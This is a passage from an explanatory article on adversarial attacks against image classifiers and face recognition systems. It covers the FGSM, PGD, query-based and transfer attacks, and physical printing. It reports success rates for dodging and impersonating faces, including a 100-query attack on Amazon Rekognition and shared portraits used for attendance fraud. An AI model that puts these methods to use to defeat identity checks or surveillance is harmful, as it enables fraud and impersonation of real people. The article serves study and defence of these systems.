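# Fooling machine vision and facial recognition, and whether better systems are harder to fool

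## How machines recognise faces and objects, and what counts as fooling them

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph shows, where the edge of the road runs, or whose face is in front of the camera. Facial recognition is the form most people encounter. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* states that about 131 million Americans use it every day, for tasks such as unlocking phones and banking apps. Police forces, border agencies and shops also use it, often on people who never agreed to it. Almost all current systems are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these parameters by training the program on examples instead of writing rules by hand.

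People can often make these systems commit a particular mistake. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained system err, usually while a human viewer still sees it correctly. Researchers had demonstrated the idea on spam filters by 2004. In 2013, two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found an effective way to compute such inputs, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Szegedy's group showed that the method worked on deep neural networks (networks with many layers) that classify images, and presented the result at a conference in 2014.

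Vision systems have become far more accurate since then. This does not show that they have also become harder to fool, because researchers measure accuracy and resistance to deception on different sets of images.

### From pixels to a label

Take a photograph of a cat. A computer stores it as a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers from 0 to 255 for the brightness of red, green and blue. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for this job, that makes 150,528 numbers. An object classifier passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple bend to the sums (without the bend, the whole stack would collapse into a single multiplication). The final layer produces one score for every class on a list, perhaps a thousand of them. A standard formula turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

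$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, and the class with the largest share becomes the label.

The developer fixes the list of classes before training, so the classifier returns one of them even for a picture of something that isn't on the list. The classes' scores share a fixed total, so raising the share for "dog" lowers the combined share of the rest. An attacker who only wants to remove the "cat" label needs any other class to score highest, which is called an untargeted attack. Making a chosen class such as "dog" score highest is a targeted attack, and it automatically removes the "cat" label too. In face recognition, getting a face matched to a chosen person doesn't necessarily stop it from matching its true owner.

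### From a face to a match

A face recogniser can't have a class for each person, since its developer has never seen most of the people it will be used on. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a NIST evaluation of 189 algorithms, observe that recognition algorithms have "no built-in notion of a particular person". Instead, the developer trains the recogniser to turn a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Two pictures of the same person should produce embeddings that are close together.

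da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, argues for abolishing the technology altogether, and along the way gives an unusually concrete account of what happens to one face. A surveillance frame starts out as about 2 million pixel values. A detector finds the face and marks five landmarks on it. Software then shifts and scales the picture so that the landmarks fall in standard positions, a step known as alignment, which leaves a square of 12,544 pixels (112 by 112). The embedding network turns the square into 512 numbers, and comparing these with another such list yields a single score.

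Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential early recogniser, from 98.87% to 99.63%, eliminating about two thirds of its errors. An attacker doesn't need to alter the embedding, because a face that the detector misses never reaches the comparison.

Training, in its simplest form, consists of many small corrections. As the Federation of American Scientists describes it, the developer's software takes two images of the same person and adjusts the parameters so that their similarity score rises, then takes images of two different people and adjusts them so that it falls. The network that results also works on strangers. Most modern systems compute the score as a cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings when one treats them as arrows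 in a space of 512 dimensions:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. If the score reaches the match threshold, the system reports that the two faces belong to the same person.

People choose the threshold, and it differs between systems. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance framework, uses 0.35, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which looks for missing people in crowds, uses 0.72, although both compute 512-number embeddings with the same method, ArcFace. Drishti's designers chose 0.72 using 200 test pairs, on which 93% of the reported matches were correct and the system found 81% of the true matches. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which system produced it and what threshold that system uses.

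### Two jobs, two kinds of error

In one-to-one verification, the system compares a new picture with one stored picture to check whether someone is, for example, the owner of a phone or the holder of a passport. In one-to-many search, it compares the new picture with a whole gallery, such as mugshots or photographs of gamblers banned from a casino, and returns either everyone above the threshold or a fixed number of the closest candidates.

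Any single comparison can go wrong in two ways. In a false match, pictures of two different people score at or above the threshold $t$. In a false non-match, two pictures of one person score below it. The rates are

$$\text{FMR}(t) = P(S \ge t \mid \text{different people}), \qquad \text{FNMR}(t) = P(S < t \mid \text{same person}).$$

Raising $t$ lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so a figure for one is nearly useless without the other. NIST's ongoing evaluation of commercial algorithms therefore fixes the false match rate, by default at one in a million, and reports the share of true matches each algorithm misses. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best performer on mugshots as of 30 March 2026 missed one in 500. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a newcomer missed about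 one in 93 on border photographs, ranking 112th out of more than 350 algorithms. Conditions can matter more than rank, since the best mugshot system misses about one in 30 when it compares visa photographs with pictures from a kiosk camera.

Searching a larger gallery makes errors harder to avoid, because every entry is another chance for a false match. If a search amounts to $N$ independent comparisons, each with false match rate $\text{FMR}$, the probability of at least one false match is $1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$. With a false match rate of one in a million and a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, that probability is about 80%. The best system in NIST's tests in early 2025 produced a false match in about one search in 300 on a gallery of that size, which under the same assumption requires a false match rate of around one in 500 million per comparison. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some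 search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, so the assumption is rough. Police investigators often drop the threshold entirely. Grother and colleagues describe searches that return, say, 50 candidates every time, whether or not the person is in the gallery, and leave the choice to a human.

### What an attacker has to do to the score

The numbers in this example are invented. Ana has enrolled in a system with a threshold of 0.40, and a new photograph of her scores 0.65 against the stored one. Ben is an unrelated person in the same system.

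| Pictures compared (invented scores) | Score | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ana, good light | 0.65 | match | match | match |
| Ana and Ana, poor light | 0.50 | match | match | false non-match |
| Ana and her cousin | 0.33 | false match | no match | no match |
| Ana and Ben | 0.05 | no match | no match | no match |

Dodging means avoiding recognition as oneself. To dodge, Ana has to bring her score of 0.65 below the threshold of 0.40, a fall of just over 0.25. Impersonation means being recognised as a particular other person. To pass as Ben, Ana has to raise her score against him from 0.05 to at least 0.40, a rise of 0.35. If the operator is worried about impostors and raises the threshold to 0.60, impersonating Ben becomes much harder because it takes a rise of 0.55. But dodging then takes a fall of just over 0.05, which bad lighting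 alone might cause. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 instead would make dodging harder and impersonation easier.

The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition to compare photos of members of the US Congress with mugshots. At the default cutoff of 80%, the system returned 28 false matches. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended a cutoff of 99% for police work.

Ana can also succeed at impersonation and fail at dodging. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, point out that one picture can match two people, because the system checks each pair separately and a high score against one person doesn't prevent a high score against another. In the invented example, the embeddings of Ana and Ben lie about 87 degrees apart, and an embedding halfway between them would score 0.72 against both, far above the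 threshold. Zhou and colleagues found such double matches among unaltered photographs. They also found that most images built to impersonate someone still matched the attacker when tried on a model whose internals the attacker had not seen. This is a serious defect for a fraudster who doesn't want to leave an identifiable face on file.

Searching a gallery of stored faces makes hiding harder and impersonation easier. To hide, a person has to stay below the match threshold against every stored picture of themselves. But if a door opens for any enrolled employee, an impostor only has to match whichever employee is easiest.

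### Errors by accident and errors by design

Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft after a facial recognition system matched his photograph to a poor surveillance still. By March 2026 the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind, none involving a picture designed to cause a false match. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the usual reasons for accidental errors. Bad exposure or a badly angled camera lowers the similarity score between two pictures of one person, while similar facial features raise the score between two people even when both photographs are excellent.

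People cause some recognition errors deliberately. NIST (2025) reports that the identity-checking company ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, by people using masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures to claim unemployment benefits. The figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. The methods can be crude. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred the pictures.

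The error rates in the previous pages of any vendor's brochure are averages over ordinary images. Write $D$ for the images that a system normally meets, $\text{err}(x)$ for 1 if it gets image $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and $A(x)$ for all the versions of $x$ that an opponent could put in its place, including $x$ itself. Then

$$\text{average-case error} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\text{err}(x)], \qquad \text{worst-case error} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \text{err}(x')\Big].$$

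A classifier's clean accuracy is one minus its average-case error. Researchers use robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still gets right under a specified attack, to estimate one minus the worst-case error. They can rarely check all of $A(x)$, so they run the best attack they have, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

A false match rate of one in a million can't rule out the existence of a slightly altered photograph that misleads the system. Suppose an opponent may change each colour value of an aligned face by up to 8 steps out of 255. The image has 37,632 such values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so the number of permitted versions of one photograph is about 46,000 digits long. NIST estimates false match rates from more than a billion pairs, which is a very large test but covers almost none of those versions. The number of untested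 versions doesn't prove that any of them would mislead the system.

Certifiers of these products already treat accidental false matches and deliberate attacks separately. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from the industry body that certifies login technology, reproduces an international standard's warning that comparing random pairs of different people does not accurately model real impostors. One of its certification levels allows at most one false acceptance in 10,000 ordinary attempts, but allows up to 15% of attempts with a given type of fake to succeed. The permitted failure rate is therefore 1,500 times higher for fakes, though a good product may do much better than both limits. The 15% limit applies to an average over fakes that a laboratory prepared, so a more inventive attacker could succeed more often.

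### Threat models

Whether a system can be fooled depends on who is trying to fool it. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change.

Attackers of facial recognition aim for dodging (which Kilany and Mahfouz call "obfuscation"), impersonation or both. Their knowledge ranges from white-box, where they have the model's parameters and everything else about it, to black-box, where they can at most submit images and see the answers. NIST (2025) notes that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 of these queries. An attacker can also compute the image on a different model and rely on transfer, meaning that the image works on the target too.

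Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box access is realistic, because companies seldom release their models' parameters. It is still worth testing, because a defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything should also hold against one who knows less. For the same reason, a serious test includes an adaptive attack, which is redesigned using knowledge of the defence.

Studies differ most in what they let the attacker change. Someone who alters an image file controls every pixel, and researchers usually limit the change with a perturbation budget, written ε, such as the 8/255 above. Someone who alters a physical object, by wearing printed glasses or putting stickers on a road sign, can't control each pixel, and the alteration has to keep working as the angle and light change. An attacker can also hold a false face up to the camera (a presentation attack) or feed fake video into the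 system, bypassing the lens. Another option is to corrupt the stored photograph, so that a later comparison gives the wrong answer even when it is carried out correctly.

Attackers are not always criminals. *AuraMask* (2026) describes filters that people can apply to their own pictures to disrupt face verification. Its threat model assumes that the system will compare a filtered photograph with an unfiltered one. Success under that assumption is not evidence that a person could evade a street camera, because they cannot filter the images it captures.

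## How a misleading image is computed

Developers train a classifier by measuring its error on an example and adjusting its parameters to reduce that error. An attacker who has the parameters can use the same calculation to adjust an image's pixels instead, increasing the error.

The usual measure of error is the loss. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, it is the negative logarithm of the share $p_y$ that the classifier gives to that label:

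$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters. If a network gives "cat" a share of 0.9 for a photograph of a cat, the loss is about 0.1. If the share falls to 0.01, the loss rises to 4.6.

The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_x L$, is a list with one number for each colour value in the image. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that value alone gets brighter, so its sign shows whether brightening or darkening the value raises the loss. Backpropagation, which developers also use in training, computes all 150,528 numbers in a single pass backwards through the layers.

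### One step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack that needs only one gradient. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every colour value by the full perturbation budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

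The formula ignores the size of each gradient entry. That makes sense when the budget caps every value separately, because changing an insensitive pixel doesn't reduce how much a sensitive one can change. To push the image towards a chosen label, the attacker computes the gradient for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

A linear model shows why such small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose the "dog" score is a plain weighted sum of the 150,528 inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 4/255 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these changes pushes the score up:

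$$\Delta s = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \tfrac{4}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 23.6$$

No input has changed by more than four brightness levels out of 255, which a viewer is unlikely to notice. If the "cat" score stays the same, the ratio of dog's share to cat's share grows by a factor of $e^{23.6}$, or about 18 billion. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the "dog" score by only about 0.06. So a classifier can correctly label a grainy photograph and still mislabel an adversarial one that looks much cleaner.

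Goodfellow and colleagues' method made a small neural network misread 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The method could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full brightness range. Changes that large are plainly visible, but people can still read the digits.

### What the limits permit

Researchers usually state the budget as a limit on one of two measures of the change $\delta$:

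$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes an ℓ∞ limit as the same cap on the change to every input value. An attacker can change all the values at once, but only slightly. An ℓ2 limit caps the overall size of the change, so the attacker can make small changes to many values or large changes to a few. Changing all 150,528 inputs by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 6.1. Within the same ℓ2 limit, an attacker could instead raise 37 colour values from zero to full brightness, enough to turn about a dozen black pixels white, and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

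Under an ℓ2 limit the size of each gradient entry does matter, so the best single step is proportional to the gradient, $\delta = \varepsilon \, \nabla_x L / \|\nabla_x L\|_2$. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this as the "Fast Gradient L2" method. Neither limit measures how noticeable a change is. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can exceed both limits, though nobody would see the difference.

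### Many small steps

A real network isn't linear, so the gradient at the original image becomes out of date as the image changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. An attacker can therefore take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this in steps of one brightness level. After each step they clipped any value that had strayed outside the budget, or outside the range from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255 they took ten steps. The general form is projected gradient descent (PGD):

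$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\Pi$ replaces the image with the nearest permitted one. For an ℓ∞ limit, $\Pi$ clips the change in each pixel value to within that limit.

Repeated steps could still stop at an image that is much less misleading than the best one available. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) checked this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and they used PGD both to test networks and to train them. The experiment covered only handwritten digits and very small photographs,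 and it can't rule out a rare, much more misleading image that all the runs missed.

### Changing the goal for faces

A face recogniser has no label to get wrong, so the attacker replaces the loss with the similarity score. Write $f$ for the embedding network, $x_{\text{own}}$ for a stored picture of the attacker and $x_{\text{target}}$ for one of the person they want to pass as. The two goals become

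$$\text{dodging: } \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x_{\text{own}})\big), \qquad \text{impersonation: } \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x_{\text{target}})\big).$$

PGD then works as before. The attacker doesn't need the system's stored embedding, because another photograph of the same person should give a similar one. An attacker trying to avoid recognition who compares the altered photograph with the original has to start with a small random change, because similarity is at its maximum when the two are identical and the gradient there is zero.

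The attack also has to survive the processing a picture goes through before it reaches the embedding network. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) computed dodging attacks on 3,000 celebrity photographs, using the same ArcFace network as the system under attack. They varied only the face detector, the program that finds and crops the face. When attacker and system used the same detector, nearly every attack succeeded. With different detectors, the success rate fell to as low as 22%. Tests that start from already cropped faces can't reveal this drop.

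Even when the attacker and the target system use the same face detector, the altered pixels slightly shift the detected face region, which noticeably weakened two of the three attacks. Croft and colleagues recovered much of the lost effectiveness by averaging the attack's objective over several detectors and resizing methods. For one attack, the success rate against an unfamiliar detector rose from 66% to 90%.

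### Attacking through queries

An attacker without the parameters can't run backpropagation, but may be able to submit images and read the scores. In principle, the attacker can then estimate the gradient by raising one colour value slightly, recording how the score changes, and repeating this for every other value. This takes 150,528 queries per gradient, which is too slow to be practical.

Practical attacks search a smaller set of changes. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues built a grey pattern for the forehead by adding soft blobs one at a time, guided only by similarity scores. This took about 10,000 queries to an ArcFace model.

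Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, needed only 100, because they used the queries to locate the target's embedding instead of improving a picture bit by bit. The attacker starts with a substitute face recogniser and 100 face images whose embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_{100}$ in that substitute are at right angles to one another. Submitting image $i$ returns a score $s_i$ against the enrolled face, which the attacker converts into an approximate cosine similarity. Each cosine is one coordinate of the unknown embedding $y$, so in the simplest version

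$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{100} s_i \, x_i.$$

A second network, trained to turn the recogniser's embeddings back into faces, then produces a picture from $\hat{y}$. A hundred coordinates can't fully determine an embedding of 512 numbers, but the estimate only has to be close enough to match. Kim and colleagues chose the 100 directions in which faces vary most. When they removed every other source of error, the estimates had an average similarity of 0.64 to the true embeddings, and more than 97% passed a threshold set to allow one false match in a million.

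The finished attack succeeded against Amazon's Rekognition for 92.8% of enrolled faces at a cutoff of 99%, which Amazon recommends for police work. An earlier 100-query attack succeeded for 0.33% when Kim and colleagues re-ran it. The newer attack's success rate ranged from 33% to 89% against three openly available recognisers, at a threshold of one false match in a million.

The resulting pictures look little like the people they match, so a human checking them might reject them. The attack also needs numerical scores, so a service could hinder it by returning only "match" or "no match", although Kim and colleagues point out that insiders might still see the scores.

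### Why an image computed on one model fools another

Kim and colleagues' method works because well-trained face recognisers arrange faces in similar ways, even when different developers built them. It succeeded only 0.13% of the time against a recogniser designed to arrange faces differently.

Transfer relies on the same kind of resemblance. The attacker needs only a substitute model, either trained or downloaded, and makes no queries. Researchers also use this approach against commercial vision-language models, because those models' parameters are secret.

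In the linear example, a change computed on one model can affect another that resembles it only slightly. If a second model also has weights of ±0.01, and their signs agree with the first model's on a fraction $a$ of the inputs, a change computed on the first model moves the second model's score by $23.6 \times (2a - 1)$. With 60% agreement, the score still moves by 4.7, nearly 80 times the typical effect of random noise. At 50%, the signs agree no more often than chance, and the expected effect is zero.

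Some of the weaknesses an attack exploits exist only in the substitute model, so exploiting them doesn't help fool the target. Computing the image on several models together favours changes that work on all of them. *Adv-TGD* (2026), an impersonation method, uses three substitutes and tests the result on a fourth model that was not used to compute it. As a baseline, it also tests unaltered photographs, which counted as successful impersonations 4.3% of the time on average and 13.6% for the worst combination of model and dataset.

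*AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025) measured how well attacks computed on an ArcFace model transfer to three other models. The attacks aimed to make 10 source faces match 100 other people, at thresholds that let through one stranger in 1,000. FGSM succeeded 99.8% of the time on the ArcFace model, but between 41% and 65% of the time on the other three. A repeated version with momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, succeeded on those three 80% to 98% of the time. An attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change fell from 100% to below 10%. It altered the pictures far less than the other attacks did, so its images passed the match threshold by only a small margin.

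The choice of substitute also affected the success rate. Replacing ArcFace with FaceNet lowered the momentum attack's success against one unseen model from 80% to 70%. Huang et al.'s own method trains a network to produce the altered faces. They found that using four substitutes instead of one raised its success against an unseen model from 69% to 91%.

They also tried the momentum attack on three commercial services, run by Aliyun, Tencent and Face++. It succeeded between 67% and 78% of the time at the same false match rate. Raising the threshold to allow only a tenth of that rate lowered the attack's success to between 37% and 67%, though the size of the drop varied greatly between services.

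### Which knowledge helps the attacker

An attacker choosing a substitute has to guess the target's architecture (how its layers are arranged) and the data it was trained on. In *FaceSec*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested which guess matters more. They trained five face recognisers to tell 100 people apart and ran dodging attacks with four levels of knowledge. An attacker who didn't know the architecture used the other four networks together as the substitute. One who didn't know the training data used a different set of photographs of the same 100 people. The whole-image attack was PGD, with 40 steps and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. The sticker attack added patches of any colour to the cheeks and forehead in the image file.

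| Target and attack | Knows neither | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace, whole image | 40% | 51% | 93% | 94% |
| FaceNet, whole image | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| ArcFace50, whole image | 87% | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| FaceNet, stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| ArcFace101, stickers | 4% | 4% | 8% | 95% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker significantly more than knowing the training data. Most of their results fit this conclusion, some by a wide margin, but there are exceptions in the ArcFace rows. The study's design probably exaggerates the difference. The attacker who lacked the training data still had pictures of the right people, and the researchers built their recognisers from published, pretrained networks, so a substitute with the right architecture probably started from the same parameters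 as its target.

These recognisers also chose from a fixed list of people, which most deployed systems don't do. Tong and colleagues attacked versions that compare embeddings instead. Using PGD without inside knowledge of the systems, they evaded VGGFace 26% of the time and FaceNet 55% of the time.

Attacks transfer less easily to systems built to resist them. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, computed attacks on a public ArcFace model and tried them on competitors' defended recognisers. Against the winner, two gradient-based methods dodged recognition 14% and 41% of the time, and impersonated someone else 6% and 20% of the time. Dodging is easier because the image's embedding can move in almost any direction away from the attacker's own, while impersonation requires moving it close to a particular person's. Drawing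 a grid of black lines over the face, which requires no gradient, dodged the winning system 71% of the time.

### From the file to the camera

Nearly all of these figures come from image files fed directly into the software, whereas a camera changes the picture before the software receives it. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and gave the cropped results to Inception, an object classifier from Google. Each row below covers 102 randomly chosen images with a budget of 8/255.

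| Attack | Accuracy on unaltered files | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on altered images after printing and photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 77.5% | 30.4% | 49.0% |
| Repeated steps | 73.5% | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 78.4% | 0.0% | 69.6% |

The attack that succeeded on every digital file rarely worked once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. Selecting the files that Inception misclassified most confidently didn't help either. Photography restored the correct label for 52% of the images from the basic repeated attack that had fooled Inception as files, and for 65% of those it had misclassified with at least 80% confidence.

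An attacker can overcome the changes that printing and photographing make to an image by including both steps in the computation. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) tested six images, five of which the classifier recognised when unaltered. After ordinary PGD with a budget of 4/255, it recognised none of the six as files but three when printed and photographed. The researchers then printed and photographed the images after every step of the attack and computed the loss from the photographs. Backpropagation can't run through a printer, so they assumed that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph. After twelve steps, the classifier recognised none of the printed images. It recognised three of them as files, because the changes had been computed for the printed versions.

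Six flat pictures held roughly square to a phone are very different from a person walking past a camera. A live face turns, the light on it changes, and the system may crop each frame differently or check whether the face is real. Kim and colleagues sent their pictures directly to Amazon's service, and they acknowledge that printing could distort the faces and that such a check could stop the attack from working. FaceSec's stickers existed only in image files. A digital success rate measures how often the matching software makes the error when it receives those exact pixels, but it is weak evidence of how often an attacker could deliver them through a lens.

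Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to alter the face that the camera sees. Huang et al. describe an office attendance system that lets employees submit their own portraits. A dishonest employee submits a portrait that matches both themselves and an accomplice, who can then walk up to the camera with an unaltered face. At the stricter threshold, such portraits matched both people between 58% and 68% of the time on the three commercial services. Those tests compared only image files, so the rate for a live accomplice could be lower.

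## Why trained vision systems have this weakness

An attacker can use the gradient to find which way to change each pixel, but that doesn't explain why a change too small for people to notice can fool the system. Researchers have argued about this for more than a decade, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) still found no consensus.

Whether more training pictures would make networks harder to fool depends on which explanation is right. More pictures should help if the networks were trained on too few, but if the cause is that they learn real patterns people can't see, more pictures may only make them learn those patterns more thoroughly.

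### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this weakness to networks responding almost linearly to inputs with many dimensions, such as the pixels of an image. As in the earlier example of the "dog" score, tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the output, and the total grows with the number of pixels. Developers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train.

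FGSM treats the network as if it were linear, so its success is evidence for this account. Simple linear classifiers have the same weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of attacked ones.

Linearity can't fully explain this weakness, though. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out that some adversarial examples exploit places where the network does not behave linearly, and that less linear networks have not proved more robust. Linearity also doesn't explain why training settles on weights that are so easy to exploit.

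If Goodfellow and colleagues are right, a bigger network made of the same parts should be just as easy to fool, even if it is trained on more data. Different training might make it harder to fool. A deep network with enough units can represent a function that resists attack, but ordinary training doesn't optimize for that resistance.

### Patterns that people don't use

Ilyas and colleagues think that the network is responding to something real. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

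$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on unaltered images, but an attacker can change an image slightly so that the feature indicates the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features.

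To test this, the researchers slightly altered training photographs so that an ordinary trained network assigned each one to a different class. They then labelled each altered photograph with that wrong class. A picture of a cat might carry the label "deer", although to a person it still showed a cat. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, each alteration was smaller (in ℓ2 size) than the change needed to turn a single black pixel mid-grey.

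Next they trained a new network from scratch on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. They did this with CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes of animals.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
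| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network in the last row got 43.7% right, when guessing would have scored 10%. If every cat in the training set is labelled "deer", a network that learns from the visible content will call normal cats deer and get almost nothing right. This network must therefore have learned from the alterations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in normal photographs of deer.

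Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They built training images that kept mainly the features used by a network trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 48.2% on images attacked with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original photographs gave 4.5% accuracy on attacked images. The training method was the same in both cases, so the data must account for much of the weakness.

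This would also explain transfer, since two networks trained on similar pictures will probably find similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tried five architectures and found that the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled those that learned best from the altered pictures.

Useful non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran built some that fool a network but contain no pattern another network could learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots specific to one set of parameters. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable.

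Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that the patterns are as real as they look. They made CIFAR-10 images that contained only non-robust features and used them for contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar embeddings to different versions of one picture. The network reached 43% of its accuracy with natural images, compared with 79% for images containing robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to learning from labels. This makes it less likely that every good learner will pick up the same hidden patterns, though it doesn't refute the mislabelling experiment's results.

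*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these patterns are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

Training still rewards a bigger network for using a pattern that helps it predict labels, and the pattern will keep working on more data from the same source. If this explanation is right, the remedy is training that penalises fragile features.

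### Features that share space

In papers from 2025 and 2026, researchers look for the cause inside the network. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. This is called superposition. Suppose a network stores three features as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Raising one feature by 1 then lowers the reading for each of the other two by 0.5. An attacker can use this interference to change one feature by changing others that overlap with it.

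Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues showed in synthetic tests that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2025). Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training reduces superposition. It is still unknown whether reducing superposition would make a full-sized network robust.

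Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this with the work of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, the ones that interfere most with others, so it has fewer features to pack in. It's hard to say how scale would affect this, because a larger network has more room for features but may also learn more of them.

### Too few pictures

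Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many examples a learner needs. In their model, an image is a list of $d$ numbers. The two classes have average images $\theta$ and $-\theta$, and the entries of $\theta$ are typically about 1 in size. Each image is its class average plus random noise of size up to roughly $d^{1/4}$ in every entry.

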